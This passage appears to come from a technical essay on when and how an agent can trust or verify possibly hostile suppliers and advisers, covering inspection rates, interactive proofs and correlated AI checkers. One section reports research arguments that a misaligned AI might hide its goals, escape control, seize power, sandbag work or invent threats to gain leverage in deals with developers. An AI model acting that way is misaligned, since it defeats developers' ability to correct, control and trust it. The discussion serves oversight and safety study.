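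A single small trial helps very little against a strategist, which would pass the trial and betray the agent in the second dealing. Without a trial, the agent should deal only if it believes the probability that the supplier is not hostile is at least 0.50. A first dealing at a tenth of the usual size lowers that threshold to 0.49 when the hostile suppliers are strategists, compared with 0.10 when they always do harm.

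The agent could instead keep all the dealings small for a fixed period and then move straight to full size. If there are at least 32 small dealings first, a strategist would rather betray the agent immediately, for 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, than wait for the full stake. But the agent also loses by waiting so long. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, the 32 small dealings lower the threshold only from 0.49 to 0.43. If it is 0.99, they lower the threshold from 0.09 to 0.013. A long probation is therefore worthwhile mainly when the agent is more patient than the counterpart.

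This assumes that the strategist knows the schedule, and that the agent knows how patient the strategist is and how much it gains by betrayal. The agent will usually have to guess both. Guessing that the strategist is patient is safer, because a patient strategist can wait through a longer probation.

The agent can also change the payoffs. If it let the supplier earn 0.3 times the stake instead of 0.2, permanent cooperation would be worth 3 times the stake, as much as betrayal. If the supplier earned more than 0.3, it would prefer to remain honest at constant stakes. Limiting what a package can reach has a similar effect, because it reduces the gain from betrayal.

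### When a good counterpart has to prove itself

Testing can also change the behaviour of a counterpart that means no harm. In the model of Deb and colleagues, mentioned earlier, an expert runs the risky arm and wants the client to keep consulting it. Even a good expert may take bad gambles to prove itself.

In each period, the client decides whether to consult the expert, and loses c if it does. A good expert then has a sound idea with probability λ, a doubtful one with probability μ, and otherwise a worthless one. A bad expert has only worthless ideas. The expert sees which kind of idea it has and decides whether to act on it. Sound ideas always succeed, doubtful ones succeed with probability q, and worthless ones always fail. The client gains 1 from a success and loses K from a failure. The expert gains 1 whenever the client consults it, whatever the result.

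If the client is certain that the expert is good, the expert doesn't need to prove it and is free to act only on sound ideas. The client then earns λ − c per period on average, for a total value of V = (λ − c)/(1 − d).

The client can always offer a simple test, in which it consults the expert once, keeps it permanently after a success and dismisses it otherwise. A good expert will then act on doubtful ideas as well as sound ones. If the client's belief that the expert is good is p, the test is worth at most

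p(λ + μq)(1 + dV) − pμ(1 − q)K − c.

The first term is the value of a success, including the business that follows, and the second is the loss from doubtful ideas that fail. If their sum is zero or negative, and a proven expert can expect further business, the client never consults the expert. This is the breakdown described earlier.

Suppose λ and μ are both 0.3, q is 0.2, c is 0.1 and d is 0.9, which makes V equal to 2. If a failure loses the client 3, the test is worth 0.29p − 0.1, and the client should try the expert when its belief p is above about 0.35. If a failure loses 10, the test is worth −1.39p − 0.1, which is negative at every belief. The client then gets nothing from an expert it is 99.9% sure of, although it would get 2 from one it was certain about.

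The proof that the client cannot find a cleverer way of testing the expert over many periods goes roughly as follows.

1. Consulting the expert costs money, so the client gives up when its belief is low enough.
2. If no success arrives, there must therefore be a last consultation. (A patient client might try to continue forever with a belief that never quite falls to that level, but successes would then become too rare to cover the cost.)
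3. At the last consultation, the expert loses its job unless it succeeds. A failure is no worse for it than doing nothing, so it acts on a doubtful idea.
4. The client expects this, and the consultation is worth less than nothing to it. It would therefore have stopped earlier, which contradicts the assumption that this was the last consultation.

Paying the expert doesn't solve the problem. A bonus for success makes gambling more attractive, and the client can't credibly promise a bonus for holding back at the last consultation, because the client is about to leave and has no reason to pay. Making the expert compensate the client for failures does help, because the expert then no longer wants to try doubtful ideas. Deb and colleagues similarly suggest paying experts in company shares, which expose them to losses as well as gains.

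Patience also helps. With a discount factor of 0.99, V is 20, and the test is worth trying at any belief above 0.02, even if a failure loses 10. A good expert is then valuable enough for the client to tolerate its gambles. The relationship breaks down when the client cares about the future, but not quite enough to accept that risk.

#### Agreeing on an ending

The relationship can also work if both sides agree in advance when it will end. In the simplest arrangement, the client consults the expert for a fixed number of periods. Since the results can't change how long the job lasts, the expert has no reason to gamble and is free to act only on sound ideas.

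With a loss of 10 from failure and a belief of 0.9, as above, the arrangement can last up to nine periods. After that, an expert with no successes would be so unlikely to be good that another consultation would not be worthwhile. The nine periods are worth about 1.04 to the client, compared with nothing from an open-ended relationship.

The client has to let the expert go even after a success has proved that the expert is good, which is when the relationship is most valuable. If the expert suspects that the client will keep a proven expert after all, the expert has a reason to gamble again.

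Deb and colleagues also construct a less wasteful arrangement, in which the client keeps a successful expert in some cases.

| Consultation | What a good expert acts on | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Sound ideas only | Success: permanent job. Failure: dismissal. No action: second consultation |
| Second | Sound and doubtful ideas | Success: permanent job. Otherwise: third consultation |
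| Third | Sound ideas only | The relationship ends, whatever the result |

In the first consultation, the expert doesn't gamble on a doubtful idea because a failure would forfeit its second chance, and a sound idea is more likely to arrive next time than a doubtful one is to succeed now. The second consultation is expected to do more harm than good on its own, but the expected benefit of the third makes up for it. This works only if a failure is somewhat, but not far, too harmful for the simple test.

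The model gives a reason for term limits, because a politician who can't be re-elected has less need to try risky policies to look active. It also supports subscriptions over advertising for news sites, because a site that has already been paid doesn't have to win each click with a doubtful story. Deb and colleagues find that the breakdown still occurs under several changes to the model, including small costs of acting and a small chance that bad experts succeed.

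An agent should be careful about applying this to a supplier that might be a strategist. In the model, the expert is harmless in its last period because it gains nothing from a failure. A supplier that earns 3 by betrayal and 0.2 by honesty will betray the agent in the last dealing if it knows which one that is. With a discount factor of 0.95, it will behave well until then, because betraying the agent at any earlier dealing earns 3, while dealing honestly once more and betraying the agent at the next dealing earns 0.2 + 0.95 × 3, or 3.05. An agreed ending therefore suits a counterpart whose worst fault is gambling to impress, but is dangerous with one that can profit from betrayal.

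### Exploration that provokes the counterpart

In the cases above, the counterpart's behaviour depends on how the agent tests it. A single experiment can permanently end a good relationship. Suppose the package agent and a partner exchange packages in each of 100 periods. Each can test its package before sending it, which takes work, or send it untested. The agent earns 3 if both test, 5 if only the partner does, 1 if neither does and 0 if only the agent does. The partner tests its packages until the agent sends an untested one, then never tests again.

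The agent cooperates for nine periods, then sends an untested package in period 10 to see what happens. It earns 5 that period, but the partner then stops testing. The agent's best choice is to stop testing too, which earns it 1 in each of the remaining 90 periods. Its total is 27 + 5 + 90 = 122, compared with the 300 it would have earned without the experiment.

Ordinary regret leaves out most of this loss because it doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted to other choices. The partner tested its packages in the first ten periods and not in the other 90. If those choices are held fixed, an agent that never tested would have earned 10 × 5 + 90 × 1 = 140, and one that always tested would have earned only 30. The agent earned 18 less than the better of these totals, so its regret is 18. By this measure, the agent should probably have stopped testing sooner.

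Arora and his co-authors proposed *policy regret*, a measure that takes the partner's reaction into account. It compares what the agent earned in total with what it would have earned if it had followed another policy from the start and the partner had responded to that policy.

| Alternative policy | Total against the partner's actual choices | Total if the partner had reacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
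| Always test | 30 | 300 |
| Never test | 140 | 104 |
| Agent's regret | 18 | 178 |

If the exchange lasted 1,000 periods, the agent's ordinary regret would still be 18, which is almost perfect learning by that standard, but its policy regret would be 1,978.

No method can guarantee low policy regret against every counterpart with an unlimited memory. Two partners may seem identical before the first dealing, yet one will reward the agent forever only if its first package is a chart, and the other only if it is a map. Whatever the agent sends first will be wrong for at least one of them, and it can't try again.

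The agent can do better if the counterpart reacts only to the last few dealings. It can then follow one policy long enough for old actions to stop mattering, measure the results, and try another. Arora et al. show that grouping rounds in this way can turn an ordinary regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that is an increase from about 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants. But in the package exchange the partner never forgets, so the agent has to decide whether to experiment before it knows how the partner will respond.

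One solution is to explore before meeting the real counterpart. Pedersen and Crandall, in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026), train agents in simulated games where they can gain from cooperation but also lose to competitors. A common training method has the agent mostly choose what looks best and occasionally try something at random. In these games, the agent often settles on one strategy, which changes how the other players behave and makes the strategy look right. Pedersen and Crandall instead have the agent first choose completely at random, then act on its best guesses. Agents trained this way adapted better in all three games in the study.

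Their scoring method is also useful here. An agent's overall score is the lower of two scores, one for how well it does against uncooperative counterparts and one for how well it does with cooperative ones. An agent that refuses everyone gets a perfect first score but zero on the second, so its overall score is zero. An agent that accepts everything also gets zero overall if hostile counterparts can do it the greatest possible harm.

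Practice in simulation can teach the agent that some partners never forgive, but not whether this partner is one of them. If the agent already has a good relationship with the partner and would lose a lot if it ended, the agent should weigh that loss when deciding whether to experiment.

### Refusal that makes the other side hostile

Expecting to be refused can also lead a counterpart to hide problems. Suppose a supplier discovers that it has accidentally sent a harmful package, and its future business with the agent is worth 1.8. If the agent permanently refuses any supplier that admits a fault, the supplier loses all 1.8 by reporting the problem. If it keeps quiet and has a 30% chance of being found out, it loses only 0.54 on average.

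The agent could promise to keep any supplier that reports its faults and pays compensation of 0.4. The supplier would then prefer to report. But a supplier that could earn 3 by planting harmful code could plant it, report it, pay the 0.4 and keep the business. The promise is safe only if the compensation is larger than anything the supplier could gain from the harm.

Some AI safety researchers make a similar argument about AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'. They expect most such systems to be only partly misaligned, so there should be deals that both sides prefer to conflict. But developers who discover a misaligned system normally retrain it or shut it down. A system that expects this does best by hiding its goals, and perhaps by trying to escape control, even if it would rather make a deal. In one hypothetical example, a system thinks it has a 20% chance of seizing power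 and a 10% chance of destroying the world in the attempt. It might accept a modest share of future resources instead, if it could propose such a deal.

In exchange, developers could ask for evidence that the system is misaligned, for honest work that it would otherwise do badly on purpose, or for a promise not to seize power. Evidence is the easiest to trade for because developers can often check it immediately. They may not be able to judge the quality of work such as safety research for months or years, and they can't verify a promise about future conduct when they make the deal.

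The researchers who propose these deals also list many reasons why they might fail.

- **Too little to gain.** A company can't promise resources that belong to governments or future generations. There may also be only a short time between the point when developers can control a system without a deal and the point when it is too powerful to accept anything they can offer.
- **The system's distrust of people.** Developers can give a system false information or train false beliefs into it, so it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test. It can't own property or enforce a contract, and the people it deals with may break their promises or lose the authority to keep them.
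- **People's distrust of the system.** A system may pursue different goals in different conversations, so that one copy agrees to a deal and another ignores it. Its goals may also change over time, and it may deliver poor work that nobody can check.

These factors roughly multiply, so a deal is impossible if any one of them falls to zero. One proponent thinks that this will rarely happen and that a generous enough offer can partly make up for weak trust. The proponent is less than 80% sure that there will be a large and obvious range of deals acceptable to both sides.

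Several suggested remedies resemble the advice for dealing with strategic suppliers. Developers could start with small deals that both sides can complete quickly, pay in a form they can't take back, and build a record of keeping their word. They could also tell every system, whether misaligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that considering an offer wouldn't reveal whether it was.

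Developers often use invented situations to find out how a system behaves when it thinks it can get away with something, and a fake offer of a deal might be an effective test. But each fake offer gives later systems a reason to doubt real ones. Some proponents of making deals with AI systems therefore want developers to promise publicly never to use fake negotiations as tests, and to keep that promise long enough for their record of keeping it to enter the data that later systems learn from.

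They also warn that an open offer to negotiate could reward misalignment, because a system that can obtain resources by threatening harm has a reason to invent threats. They don't claim to have solved this problem, but they point out that better safety measures would reduce what a system can demand, since one with a 5% chance of seizing power has less leverage than one with a 20% chance.

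## Checking what a counterpart supplies

So far, the agent has mostly either refused packages or installed them and observed the result. Sometimes it does better to check a package first and install it only if it passes. Suppose, as before, that a good package is worth 1 to the agent and a harmful one loses it 10. Checking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, catches 90% of harmful packages and never rejects a good one. The agent deals with the counterpart only once and believes the package is good with probability p.

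| What the agent does | Average payoff | p = 0.60 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then install if it passes | p − 10(1 − p) × 0.1 − 0.5 = 2p − 1.5 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Install unchecked | p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 | −3.40 | −0.65 | 0.67 |

Checking is better than refusing when 2p − 1.5 is above 0, which means p is above 0.75. Installing unchecked is better than checking when 11p − 10 is above 2p − 1.5, which means p is above 8.5/9, or about 0.94. The agent should therefore refuse when p is below 0.75, check when it is between 0.75 and 0.94, and install unchecked when it is higher.

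For a gain g, a loss L, and a check that costs c and catches a share q of harmful packages, the agent should check when p is between

(c + (1 − q)L)/(g + (1 − q)L) and 1 − c/(qL).

At the lower boundary, the gain from good packages equals the cost of the check plus the harm it fails to prevent. At the upper boundary, the average harm the check prevents, (1 − p)qL, equals its cost.

| Cost of the check | Harmful packages caught | Refuse below | Install unchecked above |
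| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A lower-cost check is worth using over a range of beliefs that is wider at both ends. A more accurate check mostly helps with suppliers the agent would otherwise refuse, because when a supplier is probably good, there is little harm left to prevent. The check in the last row is never worth its cost. A check is most valuable at a belief of 10/11, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between installing and refusing, and even there a check that catches half of the harmful packages saves only 0.45.

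Even a free check that catches 90% of harmful packages is useless if the agent's belief that a package is good is below 0.50. Good packages always pass and harmful ones pass a tenth of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the package is good by 10. The agent needs odds of at least 10 to 1 to install, and one pass can't raise them that high if they start below even.

Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold a treatment, order a test or treat at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives the two boundaries. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan points out that the derivation treats a test's accuracy as fixed, although many tests return a number and the doctor chooses the cutoff. Ignoring that choice makes doctors test too rarely. The package agent could make the same mistake with a scanner that gives each package a suspicion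 score. Suppose a stricter cutoff catches 98% of harmful packages but rejects 10% of good ones. Using it is worth 1.1p − 0.7, which is positive once the agent's belief p reaches 0.64. An agent that only considered the original cutoff would refuse without checking whenever p was between 0.64 and 0.75.

A check is worth more if more dealings might follow. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the supplier is either always good or always harmful. Without checks, the agent should start dealing if it puts the probability that the supplier is good at 0.50 or higher. Checking only the first package reduces the value of a good supplier from 10 to 9.5 and leaves an average loss of 1.5 from a harmful one. The threshold then falls to 1.5/11, or about 0.14.

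### Results that are easier to check than to produce

As a check becomes more accurate, the lower boundary approaches c/g, where c is the work of checking an item and g is the work the agent saves by not producing it itself. If a nearly perfect check takes a twentieth of the work of producing the item, the agent can save work overall by using a supplier whose items are wrong nine times out of ten, even though it discards most of them, provided that examining a bad item does no harm.

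For instance, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, no matter who suggested the numbers.

Multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) is a more useful example, because neural networks do it constantly. A supplier claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. By the standard method, computing AB takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test, published in 1977, checks the claim without computing AB:

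1. Choose a list t of n random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t, and reject the claim if the two answers differ.

Each multiplication by a list takes about n² steps. For n = 1,000, one test takes about three million steps, compared with a billion to compute the product.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the supplier claims the last number is 13.

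| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Reject |

The test always accepts a correct product and accepts a wrong one at most half the time. If a number in column k of C is wrong, changing only the kth entry of any t changes the difference between the two answers, so at least one of the two versions of t exposes the error. After 20 tests with fresh lists, which take the agent about 60 million steps, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of having passed them all. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking computations done by language models, describes a version that draws the random entries from a larger set of numbers. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near a billion, a single test has at most about a one in a billion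 chance of missing an error.

These bounds don't depend on the supplier's motives or skill, because the randomness comes from the agent. But the supplier must commit to its answer before it learns t. If it knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put an error anywhere in the second column without being caught. The protocol in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the claimed product before drawing the secret challenge. The protocol makes the test optional because, for small matrices, reading the numbers can take longer than doing the multiplication. The test also saves no work when the supplier has only multiplied a matrix by a list, since repeating that multiplication takes no more work than the test.

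### Questioning a supplier that knows more

Freivalds' test is a simple case of an *interactive proof*, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. An honest prover must have a high probability of convincing the verifier of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a verifier can solve many more kinds of problem this way than it could alone.

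*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a customer who buys a trained model. The seller claims that the model is wrong in 15% of cases and that no model of the same kind would do much better. The customer can check the first claim with a modest number of labelled examples. The second is much harder to check, because finding the best model of that kind seems to require repeating the training.

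The seller can sometimes prove this with a short certificate. Suppose each model labels every item that scores above some cutoff 1 and the rest 0. The seller points out that 15% of items score below 40 but have the true label 1, and another 15% score above 60 but have the true label 0. Any cutoff below 40 gets the whole second group wrong, and any other cutoff gets the whole first group wrong, so every model mislabels at least 15% of items. The customer only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a fixed number of random examples.

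Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for models that combine d such cutoffs, the customer needs on the order of √d examples to check one, while learning it from scratch takes on the order of d. With 10,000 cutoffs, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is looser, allowing an error rate of up to about twice the best possible. For another kind of model, they prove that checking takes about as many examples as learning, so the customer gains almost nothing from the seller's help.

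They also give a method for a customer that needs the seller to look things up. The customer mixes in questions whose answers it already knows, in a way that the seller can't detect. A seller that lies often enough to matter will probably get one of them wrong. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) continues this work and studies cases where the verifier needs far fewer queries than the prover.

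People also make mistakes when they check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who reviews a language model's claim by asking for details and checking them. In one example, the model has written a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random each round, correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each round has a 0.9% chance of exposing it. The reviewer needs 332 passes in a row to keep the chance of accepting such a schedule below 5%. With a 10% error rate, the reviewer would almost certainly have rejected a good schedule by then too. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better.

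Freivalds' test works so much better because a single wrong number affects half of all possible challenges, whereas a scheduling conflict appears in only one place. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a person with exact arithmetic tools reviews a 20 × 20 matrix product. With five rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is about 3%, and the chance of accepting a right one is above 91%. With four rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product exceeds the 5% target, and with six, the reviewer rejects too many right ones. The rates of human error behind these figures were assumed, not measured in an experiment.

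Most claims a supplier makes have no test like this. Researchers have therefore tried training language models to write answers that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. They reward the language models for convincing the verifier, which is also learning to spot wrong answers. This can make the answers worse. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of the loss by training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check. Half the time, the second model has to argue for a wrong answer instead, which gives the verifier practice at detecting deception.

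| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics problems |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to solve | 57.0% |
| Solver plus separate rewriting | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

Part of the gap may exist because the single model, as Kim and Lee note, wasn't given room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and their models were small and old. The verifier became harder to fool over two rounds of training, but only against the liar it trained with. Freivalds' bound holds against every possible supplier, and an agent shouldn't expect a trained verifier to be nearly as safe against a supplier that is looking for the verifier's weaknesses.

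### Random inspection

If a supplier responds to incentives, the agent can get most of the benefit of checking by inspecting a small share of packages. Suppose the supplier gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 9 if it is caught. If the agent inspects a random share x of packages and inspection always detects cheating, the supplier's expected gain from cheating is (1 − x) − 9x, or 1 − 10x. This is negative when x is above 10%, so a supplier that cares only about its own payoff stops cheating.

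*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for companies that handle personal data. They comply if their gain from breaking the rules is less than the probability of detection times their total loss if caught. That probability depends on both the number and quality of inspections. In the book's example, an auditor looks at 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor then has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three.

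The agent therefore has to run the check that catches 90% of harmful packages on 11% of all packages. Each check uses up 0.5 of value, an average of 0.06 per package, so each package is worth 0.94 if the supplier is deterred. Checking every package would leave 0.5. This low rate depends on the penalty. If the supplier loses only 1 when caught, the required rate with a perfect check rises to 50%. If the supplier can come back under a new name and loses almost nothing, the agent has to check nearly everything. The rate also has to rise with the supplier's gain from cheating. When a larger order raises that gain to 5 and the penalty stays at 9, the agent needs to inspect at least 5/14 of such orders, or 36%.

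#### Keeping up the inspections

With a fixed mixture, the agent can reasonably inspect less after a long clean record, because the record is evidence about later packages. A strategist's record is clean because of the inspections, so if the agent drops the rate from 10% to 5%, cheating is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the supplier, however many clean packages it has sent.

This creates a difficulty for an agent that makes a new decision about each package. If it expects honesty, it saves money by not checking, but if it doesn't check, the supplier cheats. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) says that such games typically have a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides choose at random. Here the agent checks 11% of packages, which leaves the supplier indifferent between cheating and honesty, and the supplier cheats in 5.6% of dealings, which leaves the agent indifferent about checking.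 The agent's belief in each package is then 0.94, the upper boundary found above, and a package is worth 0.39 to it.

The agent could get 0.94 instead by publicly committing to check slightly more than 11% of packages, whatever the supplier's record. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this kind of commitment "leadership" in *Inspection Games*. It works only if the supplier believes it, so the agent might publish its inspection log or let an outside program choose which packages to check.

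A fixed budget of inspections is much less effective if the supplier can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game devised by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. Suppose the agent can inspect only one of two packages, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9. Whatever the agent does, the supplier can expect to gain at least 1/11, even though an inspection rate of 50% looks like far more than enough. If the agent inspects the first package, the supplier knows that the second is safe to poison, and if the agent always saves its inspection for the second, the first is safe. The agent can remove this opportunity by deciding independently for each package whether to inspect it, with no fixed total.

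#### Checking only some reports

The agent can also get by with fewer checks if it arranges payments so that the counterpart rarely has a reason to lie. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studies people who know their own income when others must pay to learn it. He offers the cost of checking as one explanation for simple debt, where the borrower owes a fixed sum however well things go.

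Suppose a business earns 2, 8 or 14 with equal probability, and an investor is to receive 4 on average. If the investor takes half the earnings, the owner has a reason to understate them, so the investor must check whenever the owner reports 2 or 8. If the owner instead owes a fixed 5, they pay 5 after earning 8 or 14 and hand over everything after earning 2. The investor still receives 4 on average but has to check only when the owner says they can't pay.

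A package agent could similarly pay a fixed price for ordinary deliveries and check a delivery only when the supplier asks for extra money or wider access. This protects the agent against false claims about costs, but not against a harmful package delivered at the ordinary price.

### Output, process and counterpart

A check can cover the item itself, how the supplier made it, or the supplier.

| What the agent checks | Example | What it can miss |
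| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Running a package in an isolated copy of the system | Harm that starts later or under conditions the agent didn't test |
| Process | Proof that the supplier built the package from the stated code | Faults in the stated code |
| Identity | A digital signature | A genuine supplier that has turned hostile or lost control of its signing key |
| Record | Reports of past deliveries | A strategist waiting for higher stakes |
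| Source code of a program | Reading the code of an AI agent before dealing with it | Hidden conditions, or a different program running in its place |

Checking the process is useful when the agent can't judge the output. For instance, it might pay for an answer from a large language model and suspect that the supplier used a cheaper model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the supplier proves that the input to each matrix multiplication in the model came from the previous step, that the arithmetic is right, and that the weights match a fingerprint published beforehand. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by having the supplier prove only the beginning and end of the computation and a random sample of the steps between. If one of 80 intermediate steps is wrong, an auditor who samples eight has a 10% chance of finding the error.

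Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show that the answer is good. Goldwasser and her co-authors point out that a seller of trained models may run the promised training exactly as described but on skewed data, or run it on good data and still get a poor model.

An identity check connects the agent's other evidence about a supplier, but it adds nothing by itself if the agent knows nothing about that supplier. Without the check, a supplier could send clean packages under one name and harmful ones under another, and escape the penalty that makes random inspection work.

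### Harm outside the check

A check that catches 90% of the harm one month may catch none the next if the supplier knows how it works. If the agent always runs packages for an hour before installing them, a harmful package that waits two hours before acting will pass. If 30% of the harmful packages do this, the check catches 63% of the harm, and the range of beliefs in which it is worth using shrinks from 0.75–0.94 to 0.89–0.92. If a strategist makes all of its harmful packages wait, the agent loses 0.5 by checking and catches nothing. Worse, the agent will treat each pass as strong evidence that the supplier is benign.

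The agent can vary how long it tests, what data it uses and which parts it examines, and choose these at random after the supplier has delivered, so that the supplier can't steer the choice. In the scheduling example, Zhang and colleagues also consider a reviewer who picks only one question in five at random and bases the rest on the conversation. The number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663, because a clever prover could direct the other questions away from the conflict.

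Some harm shows only after installation. Suppose a hostile supplier's packages start leaking data immediately, each causing the agent a loss of 10, but the first leak takes five periods to discover. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that installs one package per period loses 41 before it finds out, so it should start only if it puts the probability that the supplier is benign above 0.80. If it installs one package and waits five periods before the next, the threshold falls to 0.59, because waiting limits it to one bad package if the supplier is hostile, though it gives up four good ones if the supplier is benign. An agent that can't pause for that long could instead cap the number of packages still in their waiting period.

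Waiting works only if the harm eventually becomes visible and the agent has some idea how long that takes. If a package stays harmless until an attacker sends it a signal, the agent can't tell how long to wait. Neither checking nor waiting will reliably expose it, so the agent has to limit what the package can access.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only if it catches harmful packages that the first one misses. Two independent checkers that each catch 90% of harmful packages together miss 1%. Starting from even odds, a package that passes both has odds of 100 to 1 of being good, a probability of 0.99. But if the second checker misses exactly the same packages as the first, the odds stay at 10 to 1, where they were after the first pass. That is the break-even point, so the package is worth nothing on average, although an agent that assumes the checkers are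 independent would value it at 0.89.

Language models used as checkers often make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more alike as their abilities improve, even after adjusting for how often better models agree because they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern, and more overlap in errors between models from the same developer.

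Choosing a checker from another company may therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better, and finds that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better when every judge's vote was counted as independent evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper AI judges built for grading, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, though some of these may be cases where the human graders disagreed.

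The agent can measure how many of the first checker's misses a second checker catches by running both on packages it knows are harmful. Suppose each check costs 0.1, the first catches 90% of harmful packages, and the agent starts with a belief of 0.60 that the package is harmless. After one pass, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the package is harmful, for an expected loss of 0.63. A second check is then worth running if it catches at least 16% of what the first one missed. A crude checker that looks for something different, such as unexpected network traffic, might do this more easily than another excellent language model. The agent should be especially wary of a pass if the supplier built the package with the same model that the agent uses as a checker.

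### Learning when results hide the harm

The bandit methods described earlier rely on harmful packages producing bad results. If a login package logs users in correctly while secretly copying their passwords, the agent records a success each time, and UCB and Thompson sampling will favour the package more and more.

Occasional thorough checks can supply the missing results, as occasional ground truth did for the agent with biased evaluators. But the agent should estimate the clean rate from the checked cases alone, because the unchecked ones carry no information about hidden harm. Suppose half of the login packages leak data. The agent installs 100, fully audits ten at random, and finds five that leak. The audited packages alone give a clean rate of 50%. If the agent also counts the other 90 as clean, it gets 95%, which is above the break-even rate of 91%, and it keeps installing packages.

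*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that sees each choice and its true payoff and can then change what the agent observes. This adversary is stronger than the one SAMBA faces, which doesn't know which arm the agent will choose. The paper shows that by falsifying only about log T results over T rounds, the adversary can make a standard learner's regret grow in proportion to T instead of the usual log T.

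The agent can defend itself if it can spend resources to see a trial's true payoff. In the simplest method, it verifies every trial until it is confident which option is best, then always chooses that option and ignores later reports. Rangi and colleagues prove that this restores regret of order log T, even if the adversary can falsify every unverified report. The method needs on the order of log T/Δ² verified trials for each inferior option, where Δ is how much worse that option is than the best. With four options and gaps of 0.1, that is about 2,800 trials out of 10,000, or 4,100 out of a million, ignoring constants. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no method can restore such low regret with substantially fewer verifications.

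A small fixed budget is much less useful. If the adversary has no limit and the agent can verify only N results across K options, regret over T rounds can be on the order of T√(K/N), whatever the agent does. With four options, 10,000 rounds and 400 verifications, this is about 1,000. The bound applies when the options differ so slightly that the agent would need many true results to tell them apart.

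The logarithmic figure applies when the adversary can falsify reports but can't change how good each option really is. A strategist can change how good its option is, and it would start sending harmful packages as soon as the agent stopped verifying. For a million packages, checking about 0.4% is enough to find the best of four fixed options, but the agent has to keep checking at least 11% to deter the supplier described above.

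## Using advice that cannot be checked

Sometimes the agent has to act on a report that it can't check, and it never finds out whether the report was true. For example, an adviser might warn that a package secretly copies data, but the agent has no tool that detects copying and would never notice the damage.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an agent in this position. The adviser, which could be an AI system, knows something that the agent doesn't. With a known probability α, the *alignment probability*, it reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it may report anything. The agent doesn't know what a misaligned adviser wants, so it assumes the worst and chooses the rule for using reports that maximises

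α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any false reports could cause).

This gives the agent a guaranteed payoff. An adviser that is merely careless or biased can't do more damage than the hostile one the agent has planned for.

### The minimum alignment probability

Suppose one of two packages has a hidden fault, each is equally likely to be faulty, and the agent can remove only one. Removing the faulty package is worth 1 and removing the sound one is worth 0. The adviser knows which is faulty. A truthful adviser names the faulty package and a hostile one always names the sound package, so an agent that follows the advice has an expected payoff of α, the probability that the adviser is truthful. An agent that ignores the advice is right half the time, so following it is better only when α is above 1/2.

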